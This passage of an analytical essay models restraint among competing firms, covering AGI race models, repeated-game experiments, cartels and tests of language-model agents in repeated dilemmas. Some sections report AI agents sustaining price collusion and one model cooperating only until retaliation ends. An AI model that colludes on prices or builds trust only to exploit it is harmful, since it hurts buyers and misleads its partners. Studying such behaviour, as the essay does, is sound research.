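| Keep racing until the rival's stop is confirmed | 1.45 | 1.65 | 1.75 |
| Stop first | 0.88 | 1.07 | 1.20 |
| Race forever | 1.18 | 1.18 | 1.18 |
| Equilibrium | Stop together, or race forever | Race forever | May stop one after the other |

With an average delay of 3.3, a firm that expects its rational rival to keep the date does best to keep it too. At a delay of 1, it does better to wait for confirmation, and since both firms would wait, neither stops. Stopping first is the better choice only when detection is faster still. In this example, the harmful range is an average delay between about 0.56 and 2.3.

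Just past that range, the guarantee is still weak. At a delay of 0.5 and trust of 8.3 percent, the probability that two rational firms race forever could be as high as 90 percent under Fudenberg and Koh's bound. If trust were 15 percent, the bound would fall to 24 percent.

The harmful effect, in which faster detection destroys a joint stop, is also confined to a narrow range of trust, between about 7 and 12 percent with these payoffs. Above that range, better monitoring never leaves racing as the only equilibrium. Below 4.7 percent, even perfect monitoring cannot prevent a race to disaster.

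### Danger that remains after stopping

Both bounds on the frontier rely on the danger ending when development stops. Fudenberg and Koh also consider a technology that stays dangerous afterwards. A firm level with its rival then stops when the growth rate of its profit falls to

λ′/(ρ + λ),

where λ′ is the rate at which the hazard is rising. A hazard that is severe but constant stops nobody, because a firm faces it either way. Suppose λ′ is 0.1 and ρ is 0.1. With a hazard of 0.1, a firm stops when its profit growth falls to 0.5, but with a hazard of 0.4 it continues until growth falls to 0.2. A firm that already lives with great danger has less future profit to protect. The danger therefore restrains firms best if they expect it to rise sharply with further development, and not if they think the damage is already done.

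The upper bound also fails if firms can restart. A threat to resume racing could then keep both firms below the bound or sustain a race beyond it. The pacing model covers the reversible case, in which firms can change speed whenever they like.

### Racing toward a loss

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of cognitive tasks. Each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety. Above a critical market size, firms race even though they expect reaching AGI to leave them worse off. In an article by her public policy school, UChicago Harris (2026), Dziuda explained that a catastrophe caused by a rival would hit a firm whether or not it had joined the race, so the firm may as well compete and hope to win.

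An invented example shows how this differs from Fudenberg and Koh's results. Two firms can each race for a prize of 100. If either races, there is a 30 percent chance of a disaster in which each firm loses 200. If neither races, each gets 0.

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 0, 0 | −60, 10 |
| **A races** | 10, −60 | −25, −25 |

If the firms choose once and at the same time, both race and each expects to lose 25. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Even the winner has little temptation to race, but a firm that holds back while the other races faces the same danger with no chance of the prize.

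Now suppose B can see A start racing and can race too before A wins. B would do so, because it loses 25 if it races and 60 if it holds back. If B responds in time with probability y, A expects 10 − 35y from racing, which is negative when y is above 2/7. The firms can sustain restraint if each has at least a 29 percent chance of responding to the other in time.

The main difference is therefore whether firms can observe and respond to one another during the race. Fudenberg and Koh class the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues as static, meaning that firms decide once and for all. The prize also matters. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, both firms keep earning profits throughout, so a rival can reduce the gain from a breach. If the first firm to reach AGI takes everything, a response helps only if it comes before then.

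In the example, once the chance of disaster exceeds one in three, a firm does better to hold back if its rival holds back. But a larger danger does not resolve the problem, because a firm that expects its rival to race still does best to race. The firms are then in a stag hunt, which resembles the middle range of the pacing model, where racing and pacing are both equilibria.

The two models also differ from each other on what one firm can achieve by slowing down. According to UChicago Harris, rivals in the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues respond to a credible commitment to safety by slowing down too. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, finds a weaker effect. When one of three labs adopts the pace that would be jointly best for all three, its rivals slow only partway toward that pace, and the industry gets only part of the benefit of a common rule.

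Gan also separates the two reasons for racing, the prize and the harm each lab imposes on the others. The model starts from the same scenario as Gan's model of a pause between countries, an 18-month race with a 75 percent probability of catastrophe. A common rule lengthens the race to 69 months and cuts the probability to 4.1 percent. Removing the prize first closes more than 90 percent of the gap between the two probabilities. The prize's share depends on which cause Gan removes first, and it averages 65 percent over both orders. If the probability at full speed is 25 percent instead of 75 percent, that average falls to 44 percent.

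The split depends on the scenario, because Gan sets the strength of the contest so that the model reproduces the assumed 18 months. But the results suggest that making labs pay for the danger they create would leave much of the race in place if the winner could expect a large prize.

Models of shared danger also differ on whether more competitors increase the risk. *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn 2025) assumes that the least restrained competitor alone determines the probability of disaster. Two rivals can then be more dangerous than ten, because a small advantage is less likely to decide the contest when there are more competitors. In Polborn's later model with Bueno de Mesquita and Dziuda, more firms make the race riskier, because splitting the same resources among more firms shifts them from safety to speed. An analyst therefore needs to know whether a new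 entrant would mainly reduce everyone's chance of winning or mainly draw resources away from safety work.

### Losses that firms ignore and dangers they doubt

Fudenberg and Koh count only the profits that a disaster would destroy. They note that firms would find pacing easier to sustain if they also cared about the harm to society. But pacing may more often be harder to sustain than their model implies, since many disasters would hurt the public and leave the firm in business.

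Suppose the hazard is constant at 0.9, but only half of the possible disasters would end a firm's profits. Each firm then acts on a hazard of 0.45, which is below the lower cutoff of 0.5. Racing is worth 1/2.45, or 0.408, compared with 0.4 for pacing, so both firms race, although outsiders face the full 0.9. A firm would make the same choice if it expected every disaster to ruin it but thought disasters were half as likely as they are.

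One such firm is enough to start a race. A rival that believes the hazard is 0.9, which is below the upper cutoff of 1, does best to race too. If the rival thought the hazard was above 1, it might slow down, but the doubter would keep pushing the frontier forward. Polborn reaches a similar conclusion for a single round. All players end up with the same level of restraint, and the player who cares most about winning, relative to the danger, determines how much they can sustain.

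Firms may reasonably disagree about the danger because they cannot measure it in advance. Polborn recalls that an early hydrogen bomb test released two and a half times the expected energy because its designers had misjudged how one ingredient would behave. An analyst should therefore estimate how large each firm believes the hazard is, and test the lowest of these estimates, not an average of expert forecasts, against the lower cutoff.

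Legal liability could make firms count more of the harm. Suppose a disaster also costs each firm that raced a penalty equal to m times its current profit per unit of time. Joint racing is then worth

(1 − λm)/(ρ − (α − β) + λ).

With one unit of time equal to six years, as before, a firm that puts the hazard at 0.45 per unit needs a penalty of about three months' profit to prefer joint pacing. The penalty must be about 19 months' profit if the firm puts the hazard at only 0.3, and nearly ten years' profit at 0.1. A small penalty is therefore enough if a firm slightly underestimates the danger, but liability is an implausible remedy if the firm hardly believes in the danger.

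*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) also recommends private liability. In its model of an AGI race, firms deploy AI at an expected loss under a wider range of conditions when the shared catastrophe is worse, because every firm suffers the harm no matter which one causes it. A penalty on only the firm responsible does deter them. But no court could collect it after human extinction, so firms would have to pay beforehand, for example through compulsory insurance that costs more for more dangerous systems.

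## Checking the theory against people and cartels

The conditions above assume that competitors calculate their interests correctly. Real managers may not, and joint breach remains an equilibrium however patient they are. Laboratory experiments can test the conditions directly because the experimenter sets the payoffs and the chance of another round. Cartels provide less controlled evidence, but they involve firms with large sums at stake.

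### Games that end at random

Experimenters can imitate an endless game in a laboratory by letting chance decide after each round whether there will be another. If the chance of another round is 3/4, players can't know in advance which round will be the last, and that chance serves as δ. Dal Bó (2005), in *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future*, had 198 students play prisoner's dilemmas in pairs this way, with another student rolling a four-sided die after each round. Once the students had played a few games, they cooperated in 9 percent of their choices when the chance of another round was 0, 27 percent when it was 1/2, and 37 percent when it was 3/4.

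Longer games might produce more cooperation even without an uncertain end, so Dal Bó had another 192 students play games with a known length of one, two or four rounds, matching the average lengths of the random games. When each round had a 3/4 chance of being followed by another, 46 percent of students cooperated in the first round, compared with 35 percent in games known to last four rounds. By the fourth round, cooperation had fallen to 35 percent in the random games and 11 percent in the fixed ones.

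Small changes in the payoffs also mattered. Both of Dal Bó's games had T = 100 and S = 10, but the first had R = 65 and P = 35, and the second had R = 75 and P = 45. The critical discount factor, δ*, is 0.54 in the first game and 0.45 in the second, so a 1/2 chance of another round falls between them. At that chance, both players cooperated in 3 percent of rounds in the first game and 19 percent in the second.

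The students understood the shadow of the future reasonably well but were far from making full use of it. Even the stricter risk-dominance threshold, which allows for doubt about the other player, is only 2/3 in both games, yet when the chance of another round was 3/4, both players cooperated in only about a quarter of rounds.

### Passing the threshold is not enough

In *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, Dal Bó and Fréchette (2011) gave 266 students much more practice. Each played between 23 and 77 games, changing partners after each one. T was 50, P was 25 and S was 12 throughout, while R was 32, 40 or 48. The table shows how often students cooperated in the first round, averaged over all their games. The fifth column shows how likely a student would need to think a cooperative partner was for the grim trigger to earn more than always defecting.

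| Chance of another round | R | δ* | Risk-dominance threshold | Confidence needed | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 32 | 0.72 | 0.82 | none is enough | 10% |
| 1/2 | 40 | 0.40 | 0.61 | 72% | 19% |
| 1/2 | 48 | 0.08 | 0.39 | 38% | 39% |
| 3/4 | 32 | 0.72 | 0.82 | 81% | 26% |
| 3/4 | 40 | 0.40 | 0.61 | 27% | 61% |
| 3/4 | 48 | 0.08 | 0.39 | 16% | 85% |

When δ was below δ*, students learned to defect. First-round cooperation fell from 29 percent in the earliest games to under 6 percent after more than a hundred rounds. When δ was above δ* but below the risk-dominance threshold, cooperation also fell, from 31 to 22 percent. It rose, from 47 to 71 percent, only when δ was above both thresholds. Even then, it ended lower than it began in three of the nine sessions.

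The same pattern holds across many laboratories. Dal Bó and Fréchette's 2018 survey, *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, pooled the choices of 2,415 people from 15 papers. By the seventh game, first-round cooperation averaged 14 percent where δ was below δ* and 49 percent where it was above. Dividing the games by whether cooperation was risk dominant gave 16 and 56 percent, a slightly better separation. When δ exceeded δ* but not the risk-dominance threshold, people cooperated about as rarely as in a game with only one round.

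Neither threshold guarantees cooperation. In one game with a 3/4 chance of another round, δ* was only 0.5, but very few people cooperated. A player who cooperated with a defector lost eight times what joint cooperation would have gained. Cooperation was high only where players needed little confidence that the other would cooperate. Dal Bó and Fréchette therefore object to the common assumption in cartel research that firms will collude whenever an equilibrium allows it.

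If a market fails the δ* test, the experiments support the prediction that restraint will not last. If it passes, the confidence a firm needs in its rival is a better guide than δ* to whether restraint will last. The two claims-handling firms do well by this measure at a δ of 0.75, because each needs only 14 percent confidence in the other.

### Would the two firms restrain?

The survey also contains an equation, fitted to the pooled data, that predicts first-round cooperation from δ and the payoffs. Entering the two firms' payoffs (16, 10, 4 and 2) gives these predictions:

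| δ | In a player's first game | In the fifteenth game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 52% | 45% |
| 0.75 | 57% | 66% |
| 0.9 | 59% | 77% |

Beginners hardly respond to δ, but experienced players respond strongly because they have learned that cooperation is worthwhile when the game is likely to continue and fails when it isn't. Early experiments found only a modest effect of repetition because each person played a single game against a programmed opponent and had little chance to learn this.

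Competitors deciding whether to keep human review are closer to beginners, since they go through the contest once. If two firms chose independently at a δ of 0.9, the first column implies about a 35 percent chance that both would start by restraining, compared with about 60 percent for experienced players. These figures are rough because they are based on students playing for cents, not companies. Companies can also talk before they choose, which most of these players could not.

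Past experience also affects what people expect of strangers. In the pooled data, players were 12 percentage points more likely to cooperate if their previous partner had started by cooperating, even though they were usually facing someone new. In Dal Bó's experiment, when each round had a 1/2 chance of being followed by another, students cooperated 38 percent of the time if they had begun the session with the longer games, but only 15 percent if they had begun with single rounds. Firms that have kept to an understanding about something else, such as a safety standard, may therefore find it easier to start restraining their use of AI.

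Meeting the same players repeatedly also matters. In an experiment by John Duffy and Jack Ochs with a 0.9 chance of another round, people cooperated 55 percent of the time with a fixed partner and 6 percent when they changed partners after every round. A market in which firms often enter and leave lies somewhere between the two.

Players did use the kinds of retaliation the theory relies on. Always defecting, the grim trigger and tit-for-tat together accounted for most of the strategies in 15 of the 17 experimental conditions for which the survey reports estimates. Tit-for-tat was popular despite its credibility problem, so many people may retaliate without working out whether doing so is in their interest.

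In Dal Bó's experiment, economics students cooperated less than others in games where cooperation could not be an equilibrium, but about as much in games where it could. Managers may still behave differently when millions of dollars are at stake.

The larger difference between these experiments and delegation is what players know. Players in the pooled experiments knew the payoffs and the chance of another round, and saw exactly what their partner had done. Firms have to estimate all of this. Masaki Aoyagi and Fréchette found that cooperation fell as the signal of the other player's behavior became noisier, so the rates above are probably too high for competitors who see only each other's prices or settlement times.

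### An experiment framed as an AI race

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* is closer to the subject. Fernández Domingos and Han recruited 471 people online, and 340 completed the experiment. Each person played a company competing with one other company to develop a technology.

In every round, both companies chose safe or unsafe development. Safe development moved a company forward one step, and unsafe development moved it one and a half. The race had a 20% chance of ending after the fifth round and after each later round, so it lasted nine rounds on average. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied companies split the prize.

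Unsafe choices also increased a player's risk of a setback, in which the player lost everything earned in the race. The risk equaled the share of rounds in which the player had chosen unsafe development, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. Only players who won or tied could suffer a setback, and one player's setback did not reduce the other's earnings.

Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered a prediction that people would choose safe development more often when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent. They also predicted that people's taste for risk, measured by a choice among gambles, would affect their choices. But in the sample they analyzed, participants chose unsafe development about 56 percent of the time in both groups, and the gambles they picked did not predict their choices in the race.

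The group with a maximum risk of 10 percent chose unsafe development 64 percent of the time, significantly more often than the other two groups. But the researchers added this group later, and 69 percent of its members were South African, compared with 23 percent in the group with a maximum risk of 60 percent. In regressions that adjust for nationality, age, sex and taste for risk, the differences between the groups are not significant.

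Fernández Domingos and Han found their main results in exploratory analyses of 2,888 choices by 338 participants, which they ran after their predictions had failed. The clearest result is that participants responded to their rival's last move. In the simpler regressions, the odds of a participant choosing unsafe development were about 2.3 times as high if the rival had just chosen it.

Some of this effect may come from similarities within pairs, because two people who both like unsafe development look as though they are copying each other. In another regression in the paper, which allows each pair its own general tendency, the effect is about 1.3 times for a player who had just chosen safe development, and it narrowly misses the usual standard of significance (p = 0.057).

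The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the title implies. After both players had chosen safe development in a round, the one who was further behind was more likely to switch to unsafe development. This result is significant in one of the two fullest regressions (p = 0.048) but not in the other (p = 0.113). If the player had just chosen unsafe development, the estimated effect of being behind is slightly in the opposite direction. People who chose unsafe development in the first round also tended to choose it later, though this result is only marginally significant in the fullest regression.

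### Was it a prisoner's dilemma?

A single round of this experiment is not a prisoner's dilemma, because two unsafe players do better than two safe ones. Game theorists call such a game Deadlock. The risk of a setback changes the totals for the whole race. The next table gives the expected points for players who stick to one choice throughout.

| Maximum risk | Unsafe against safe (T) | Both safe (R) | Both unsafe (P) | Safe against unsafe (S) | Game |
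|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 109 | 59 | 61 | 5 | Deadlock |
| 60% | 49 | 59 | 27 | 5 | Stag hunt |
| 90% | 12 | 59 | 7 | 5 | Stag hunt |

With these fixed choices, the race would be a prisoner's dilemma only if the maximum risk were between about 13 and 51 percent, and no group fell in that range. In the 10 percent group, two unsafe players did slightly better than two safe ones, so mutual restraint would not have helped them. In the other two groups, a player who expected the rival to stay safe had no reason to be unsafe in every round.

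But players could mix their choices. Someone who chose unsafe development in one round and safe development in the rest would finish half a step ahead of a rival who was always safe. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 90 percent, the chance of a setback would be only 10 percent, and the extra half step would win the whole prize. That prize was more than ten times what a safe player earned from the rounds. The experiment therefore resembles a short race more than a market in which firms earn profits every quarter.

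Fernández Domingos and Han also simulated a population in which players copy successful strategies. If players copy success strongly, unsafe choices nearly disappear once the maximum risk is well above 60 percent. But real participants still chose unsafe development more than half the time when the maximum risk was 90 percent. The simulation fits their choices best if success has little influence on which strategy players adopt, so it explains only part of what they did.

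Because the setback in the experiment hit only the player who took the risk, the results cannot show whether a shared danger would make people hold back. A disaster caused by a careless AI developer could also hurt a careful rival, but in the experiment a careful player who lost the race was safe. At a maximum risk of 90 percent, deliberately staying half a step behind an unsafe rival was even a good strategy, since the rival bore all the risk.

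The experiments suggest that competitors match the risks they see each other take. Participants saw their rival's choice, progress and accumulated risk after every round. Openness would let firms see that a rival is still reviewing its AI's decisions, but if managers react as the participants did, it could also make a breach spread quickly.

### How long cartels last

Cartels show how real firms behave over years. Members of a price-fixing cartel face much the same dilemma as firms that limit how much they delegate to AI, and no court will enforce the cartel's agreement.

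In *What Determines Cartel Success?* (2006), the economists Margaret Levenstein and Valerie Suslow reviewed studies of cartels across many industries and periods. The cartels lasted about five years on average, but many broke up within a year, while others lasted between five and ten years and some lasted for decades.

An analyst should therefore not turn the average into a constant hazard of 0.2 a year. That would imply that 18 percent of cartels fail in their first year and that the survivors face the same risk in every later year. The mixture of short and long cartel lives suggests instead that the hazard starts high and is lower for cartels that survive. Similarly, competitors that have kept human review for five years may be much more likely to keep it for another year than competitors that agreed to it last month.

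Levenstein and Suslow found that cheating broke up some cartels, but that new competitors and changing conditions were bigger problems. Price wars often began because members could not agree on how to adjust their bargain to changes in demand or costs, and cartels with an organization for making such adjustments lasted longer. The formula for δ* covers only the temptation to cheat, so relying on it alone is risky. Two firms could be patient enough to deter any breach and still abandon human review because a start-up without reviewers entered the market, or because they could not agree on which claims a better model should handle alone.

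In *Breaking Up Is Hard to Do* (2011), the same economists studied recent international cartels that competition authorities caught. Cartels were more likely to break up when their members' own discount rates rose, but market interest rates made no clear difference. This supports estimating ρ from the firms themselves, as in the earlier comparison of an incumbent with a start-up.

Punishment did not work as simply as the theory implies. Cartels that had arranged to compensate members whose sales fell short were less likely to collapse, while those that retaliated against suspected cheating were more likely to. The retaliation may not have caused the collapses, because cartels with more cheating have more to punish. The pattern is still consistent with the earlier finding that firms lose profit when they punish false alarms as well as real breaches.

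### Cartels that nobody finds

Most modern cartels are illegal and secret, so researchers mainly see those that an authority has discovered. Investigators have more time to find cartels that last longer, so long-lived cartels look more common than they are. But discovery also ends cartels that might have gone on for years, which makes cartels look less durable.

Discovered cartels can give a misleading estimate of how long cartels last. Suppose that, if undiscovered, half of all cartels would last one year and the other half nine, for a true average of five. An authority has a 10 percent chance each year of discovering any cartel still operating. It would find 10 percent of the short cartels but 61 percent of the long ones, so the long ones would make up 86 percent of its cases. But because discovery cuts many long cartels short, the average life among its cases would be only 3.8 years. With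 other numbers, the average could be too high. Studies of legal cartels, such as American export associations, avoid much of this problem, but they describe firms that could meet openly.

The cartel record also leaves out rivals that hold back without agreeing to. Cartel members usually meet, share sales figures and argue about terms. Restraint that relies only on the expectation of retaliation leaves no meeting records for investigators to find, and it may be less stable because the firms have no way to settle misunderstandings. Cartel durations are therefore better evidence about explicit agreements to limit delegation than about restraint that firms have never discussed.

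### Carmakers that held back a technology

Price cartels limit price competition, whereas restraint in delegation means using a technology less fully than one could. A closer case is the collusion between Volkswagen, BMW and Daimler over the cleaning of diesel exhaust. In July 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for it. Daimler paid nothing because it had revealed the cartel.

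Diesel cars can remove most of the nitrogen oxides from their exhaust by injecting a urea solution sold as AdBlue. A car that removes more of them uses more solution and needs a larger tank or more frequent refills. Between 2009 and 2014 the companies agreed on tank sizes and shared estimates of how much solution their cars would use. According to the Commission, they assured one another that none would compete by cleaning exhaust better than the law required, although they had the technology to do so. The Commission had never before treated a limit on technical development alone as a cartel.

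The case shows that a few large rivals can hold back an available technology for more than five years. But restraint may have been easier for them than it would be for firms deciding whether to keep human review of AI decisions. Each company could measure the tank in a rival's car, whereas a firm that stops checking its AI's decisions changes nothing a rival can buy and inspect. The carmakers probably also had less to gain from breaking their agreement, because buyers notice a car's price and luggage space more readily than its nitrogen oxide emissions. A firm that drops review saves money immediately and may win customers through faster service.

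The carmakers' restraint was also against the public interest. It saved them trouble at the expense of people who breathed the exhaust, just as restraint in the price cartels harmed buyers. Competitors' ability to hold back together does not depend on whether holding back is good for anyone else.

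## When AI systems make the moves

A firm can also delegate the choice between restraint and breach to an AI system, for instance by letting software decide each morning how many claims employees will read. The firm's behavior towards its rivals then depends on how fast the software acts, what it can observe and how much weight it gives to later profits.

### Faster moves and slow detection

Managers might reconsider such a policy once a quarter, but software could do so every day. Shorter rounds push the discount factor, δ, towards 1. For the start-up with two years' cash (ρ = 0.46), δ is 0.89 if a round lasts a quarter and 0.999 if it lasts a day. With daily rounds, almost any restraint looks sustainable under the grim-trigger formula.

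That is true only if rivals also respond within a day. If they take 17 months, the start-up can breach for more than 500 daily rounds before anyone retaliates. Money due in 17 months is worth 52 percent of its face value to the start-up, regardless of how many rounds are played in that time. With a threshold of 0.5, restraint is as fragile as it was with quarterly rounds.

Detection speeds up when software competes on posted prices, because the software can read a rival's price and match it almost at once. With a delay of one day, the start-up would hold back even if its daily gain from a breach were almost 800 times its daily loss from later retaliation. Normann and colleagues cite a study of German petrol stations in which margins were higher where both stations in a local market used a pricing algorithm, but similar to those under human pricing where only one did.

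Human review is harder to observe. An AI system that assigns claims could stop sending them to reviewers in a day, and it might also find out sooner why customers had left. But customers in the earlier example renew only once a year, so the delay would fall only from 17 months to about 12. The start-up with two years' cash could sustain restraint comfortably, but the one with one year's cash still could not.

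Reacting more often can even make detection worse. In the earlier example, B suspected a breach when A's average settlement time for a quarter fell below 4.5 days. Suppose B's software applies the same rule every week. If weekly results are independent, the weekly average has a standard deviation of 3.6 days instead of one. B would then suspect a breach in 34 percent of weeks if A keeps its review and 56 percent if A drops it. A breach makes suspicion only 1.6 times as likely, but restraint requires it to be more than twice as likely, however patient the firms are. B would do better to let its software collect data for a quarter before reacting.

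### Whose future the software counts

An AI system could be more patient than a manager who expects to change jobs. If an incumbent's short-term managers handed the decision to a system that weighed future profits as the owners do, the firm's ρ would fall from 0.37 to 0.17. But a system set to maximize this quarter's profit would breach whenever rivals needed more than a quarter to respond, no matter how patient the owners were.

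Even a system with the right goal has to plan far enough ahead. Kang shows that an agent that predicts only its rival's next move and picks the best reply can be expected to settle into an equilibrium of the single-round game, which in a prisoner's dilemma is joint breach. To sustain anything better, the agent has to infer the rival's whole strategy and compare long-term plans.

Kang tested this by having copies of Qwen 3.5-27B, a small open model, play each other in five repeated games. One version used the model unchanged, another predicted only the next move, and a third planned ahead. The results matched the theory. The next-move version fell short because of how it reasoned, since the thresholds in Kang's prisoner's dilemma and promotion game are low enough for even fairly impatient players to cooperate.

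Kang also proves that agents that plan ahead eventually come close to a Nash equilibrium if their initial beliefs give some weight to the strategy the rival actually uses. The proof does not establish which equilibrium they will reach, and joint breach is always an equilibrium. The experiment also covers only one model playing against itself, while competing firms may use different models.

### Language models and the shadow of the future

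In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) ran seven tournaments of the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Most had 24 players: two copies each of ten classic strategies, such as tit-for-tat and the grim trigger, and two copies each of two language models. Every player played every other in each of five phases, and strategies that scored well gained copies in the next phase. Payne and Alloui-Cros told the models the payoffs (5, 3, 1 and 0) and the chance that the match would end after each round.

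The basic models were OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash. The more advanced pair, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, also played a tournament with a 75 percent chance of ending. With these payoffs, the grim trigger can sustain cooperation only if δ is at least 0.5, which holds when the chance of ending is 10 or 25 percent but not when it is 75 percent. The table shows how often the advanced models cooperated overall and immediately after the other player had exploited them.

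| Chance of ending each round | Gemini cooperates | GPT-4o mini cooperates | Gemini after being exploited | GPT-4o mini after being exploited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 85% | 88% | 3.4% | 15.5% |
| 25% | 77% | 87% | 1.7% | 18.5% |
| 75% | 2% | 96% | 0% | 16.7% |

Gemini responded as the theory recommends when the game became more likely to end. But GPT-4o mini became slightly more forgiving when the chance of ending rose from 10 to 25 percent, and it returned to cooperating after 56 percent of its successful defections, up from 33 percent. At 75 percent it never defected first, and it had been eliminated by the third phase. Gemini ended with 16 of the 24 places.

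The models explained each move in writing. When the chance of ending was 25 percent, Gemini cooperated in 63 percent of the sampled moves when its explanation mentioned the horizon and 82 percent when it did not, which suggests that the horizon affected its choices. But a model can mention the horizon without acting on it. In one match, GPT-4o mini noted the 75 percent chance of ending and then cooperated to build trust for later rounds, even though the match would probably end before then.

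Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each tournament only once, so small differences, such as the one between 15.5 and 18.5 percent, may be chance. They also capped matches at 30 rounds, though few matches with a 10 percent chance of ending each round would have lasted that long. The final figure for GPT-4o mini in the last column is based on six cases.

### Newer models

Newer models behave differently from older ones, some cooperating more and others less. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models from seven developers against each other and against fixed strategies. In a prisoner's dilemma with the same payoffs and a known end after ten rounds, cooperation ranged from 1.5 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

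Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time through round nine and never in round ten. This resembles the reputation-building that Kreps and colleagues described, in which an opportunist cooperates until the end is near. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57 percent of the time in the last round, when nobody could retaliate. Cooperation changed the most among OpenAI's small models, falling from 50 percent for GPT-4o mini to 6 percent for GPT-5 Mini, though the larger GPT-5.4 cooperated 48 percent of the time. A firm that upgraded its model could therefore start breaching without any manager deciding to, and its rivals could not tell whether the breach was deliberate.

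The models' instructions matter too. In *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), six recent models given selfish goals played four kinds of social dilemma, and all of them defected when there was only one round. Repetition led to cooperation, but cooperation fell sharply when the models faced varying partners. Competition between firms that buy their AI from different developers may be more like play with varying partners than play between copies of one model.

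Faster play also creates a longer record of past moves. In *The Memory Curse* (2026), copies of the same model were told that another round was very likely, for example 99 percent, and the number of past rounds they could see varied from none to 80. The paper finds that seeing more past rounds weakens the models' intention to cooperate. A system that moves every hour would play 80 rounds in less than four days, though its owner could limit how much of the record it sees.

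Small details of an experiment can change what its results mean. In *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026), models cooperated 89 to 95 percent of the time through round 15, the last. The program had told them nothing about when the game would end, so cooperating could have been their best choice. An earlier version of the paper described a hidden end with a known upper limit, which would have made the same behavior look like a failure to reason backwards. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) recommends testing whether results survive changes in the persona, the wording of the rules and the format of the model's memory. To learn how a particular firm's AI will treat rivals, an analyst should test that system with its real instructions.

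### People facing an AI partner

For some time, firms that use AI to make these choices will compete with firms where people make them. Anwar and Georgalos (2026), in *Playing Against the Machine*, had 234 people in Britain play seven repeated prisoner's dilemmas each, with an 80 percent chance of another round (δ = 0.8). Most played against GPT-5.2 and knew it. With payoffs of 37, 30, 17 and 0, the grim trigger could sustain cooperation if δ was at least 0.35, and cooperation was risk-dominant above 0.65.

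People who could not chat cooperated in 49 percent of rounds. A single chat with the AI before each game raised this to 84 percent, and chatting before every round added less than one percentage point. People who instead chatted with another person before every round cooperated about 8 points less than those who chatted with the AI, though that gap was no longer statistically significant in the last three games.

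GPT-5.2 started by cooperating in at least nine out of ten games. Without chat, cooperation broke down in 64 percent of games, and the person defected first in almost all of them. The AI then retaliated for 2.4 rounds on average, often until the game ended. People retaliated less often and for a shorter time. They kept nearly all their promises to cooperate but carried out only about half of their threats to punish.

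There is some doubt about the size of these effects because the two groups that chatted with the AI played in Lancaster, while the groups that had no chat or faced people played in Birmingham. Anwar and Georgalos recruited similar students and used the same procedures, but any difference between the cities would affect both comparisons. They also estimate that people tended to cooperate unconditionally with the AI but copy a human partner's last move. That estimate is weak because only rounds that followed a defection could distinguish the two strategies, and these made up fewer than one in six rounds in the AI chat groups.

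### Handing prices to an algorithm

In the pricing experiment by Normann and colleagues, 300 people played five games as one of two competing sellers, with a 95 percent chance of another round after each one. Buyers paid up to 4 and bought from the cheaper seller. If the sellers competed for only one round, they would charge 2 or less. The algorithm, which had learned by playing against other algorithms, charged 4 as long as both sellers did. If the rival undercut it, it dropped to 1 and returned to 4 once both had charged 1, which made undercutting it unprofitable.

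| Average market price | First game | Fifth game |
|---|---|---|
| People set prices | 2.5 | 3.1 |
| People could hand pricing to the algorithm | 3.2 | 2.7 |
| People could take its advice and override it | 2.1 | 2.2 |

Full delegation raised prices at first and lowered them by the end. Its average effect over all five games was not significant. Prices were significantly lower overall only in the group that could override the algorithm.

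When both sellers delegated fully, they charged 4 in every round and earned 120 each per round. But in about half the markets, only one did. In a third of these, the human seller undercut the algorithm, charged 1 in the next round to get it to cooperate again, and then undercut it again. Over two rounds, the human earned 210 this way, compared with 240 from steady cooperation, while the algorithm's owner earned 30. Normann and colleagues conclude that these participants wanted to beat their rival even if they earned less themselves. The threshold formulas leave out this motive, so they can predict restraint where a competitor would give up profit to beat its rival.

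Sellers who could override the algorithm broke up cooperation that the algorithms would have sustained on their own. After one seller undercut the other, the algorithm advised both to charge 1 for a round and then return to 4. Participants often charged more than 1, which prolonged the punishment, and often ignored the advice to return to 4. Prices averaged only about 2.5 in markets where both sellers used the algorithm.

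### Easier or harder for the firms behind the AI?

AI players can make threats more believable. Suppose A expects B to retaliate permanently after a breach only half the time and otherwise to overlook it. The minimum δ needed for restraint then rises from 0.5 to 0.67. Software that always retaliates would bring the minimum back to 0.5, but would also retaliate permanently after a false alarm.

Owners can also instruct their systems to seek cooperation. In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026), agents in a repeated bidding game had instructions to signal with low bids, match a rival's low bids and punish exploitation, and their bids settled near the joint optimum. Such instructions help little if a rival's system has different ones.

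Cooperation among AI systems can break down when a few participants stop delegating to them. *Breaking Algorithmic Collusion in Human-AI Ecosystems* (Collina, Arunachaleswaran and Jagadeesan, 2025) models N sellers whose AI agents sustain high prices. One seller with at most the median profit goes back to setting prices by hand, using any simple rule that eventually does about as well as the best fixed price would have. The average market price then falls to at most (1 + ln N)/N of the highest price buyers will pay, or 33 percent with ten sellers. However, prices can stay high if the other agents can tell who has left and adapt their strategies.

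Restraint in using AI is therefore likely to become easier where competitors see one another's moves quickly and nearly all of them use systems that retaliate predictably. Decisions about human review usually meet neither condition, so handing those decisions to AI will probably make restraint harder. The evidence is indirect, because the players in these experiments chose prices, bids or abstract moves, not how much human review to keep.

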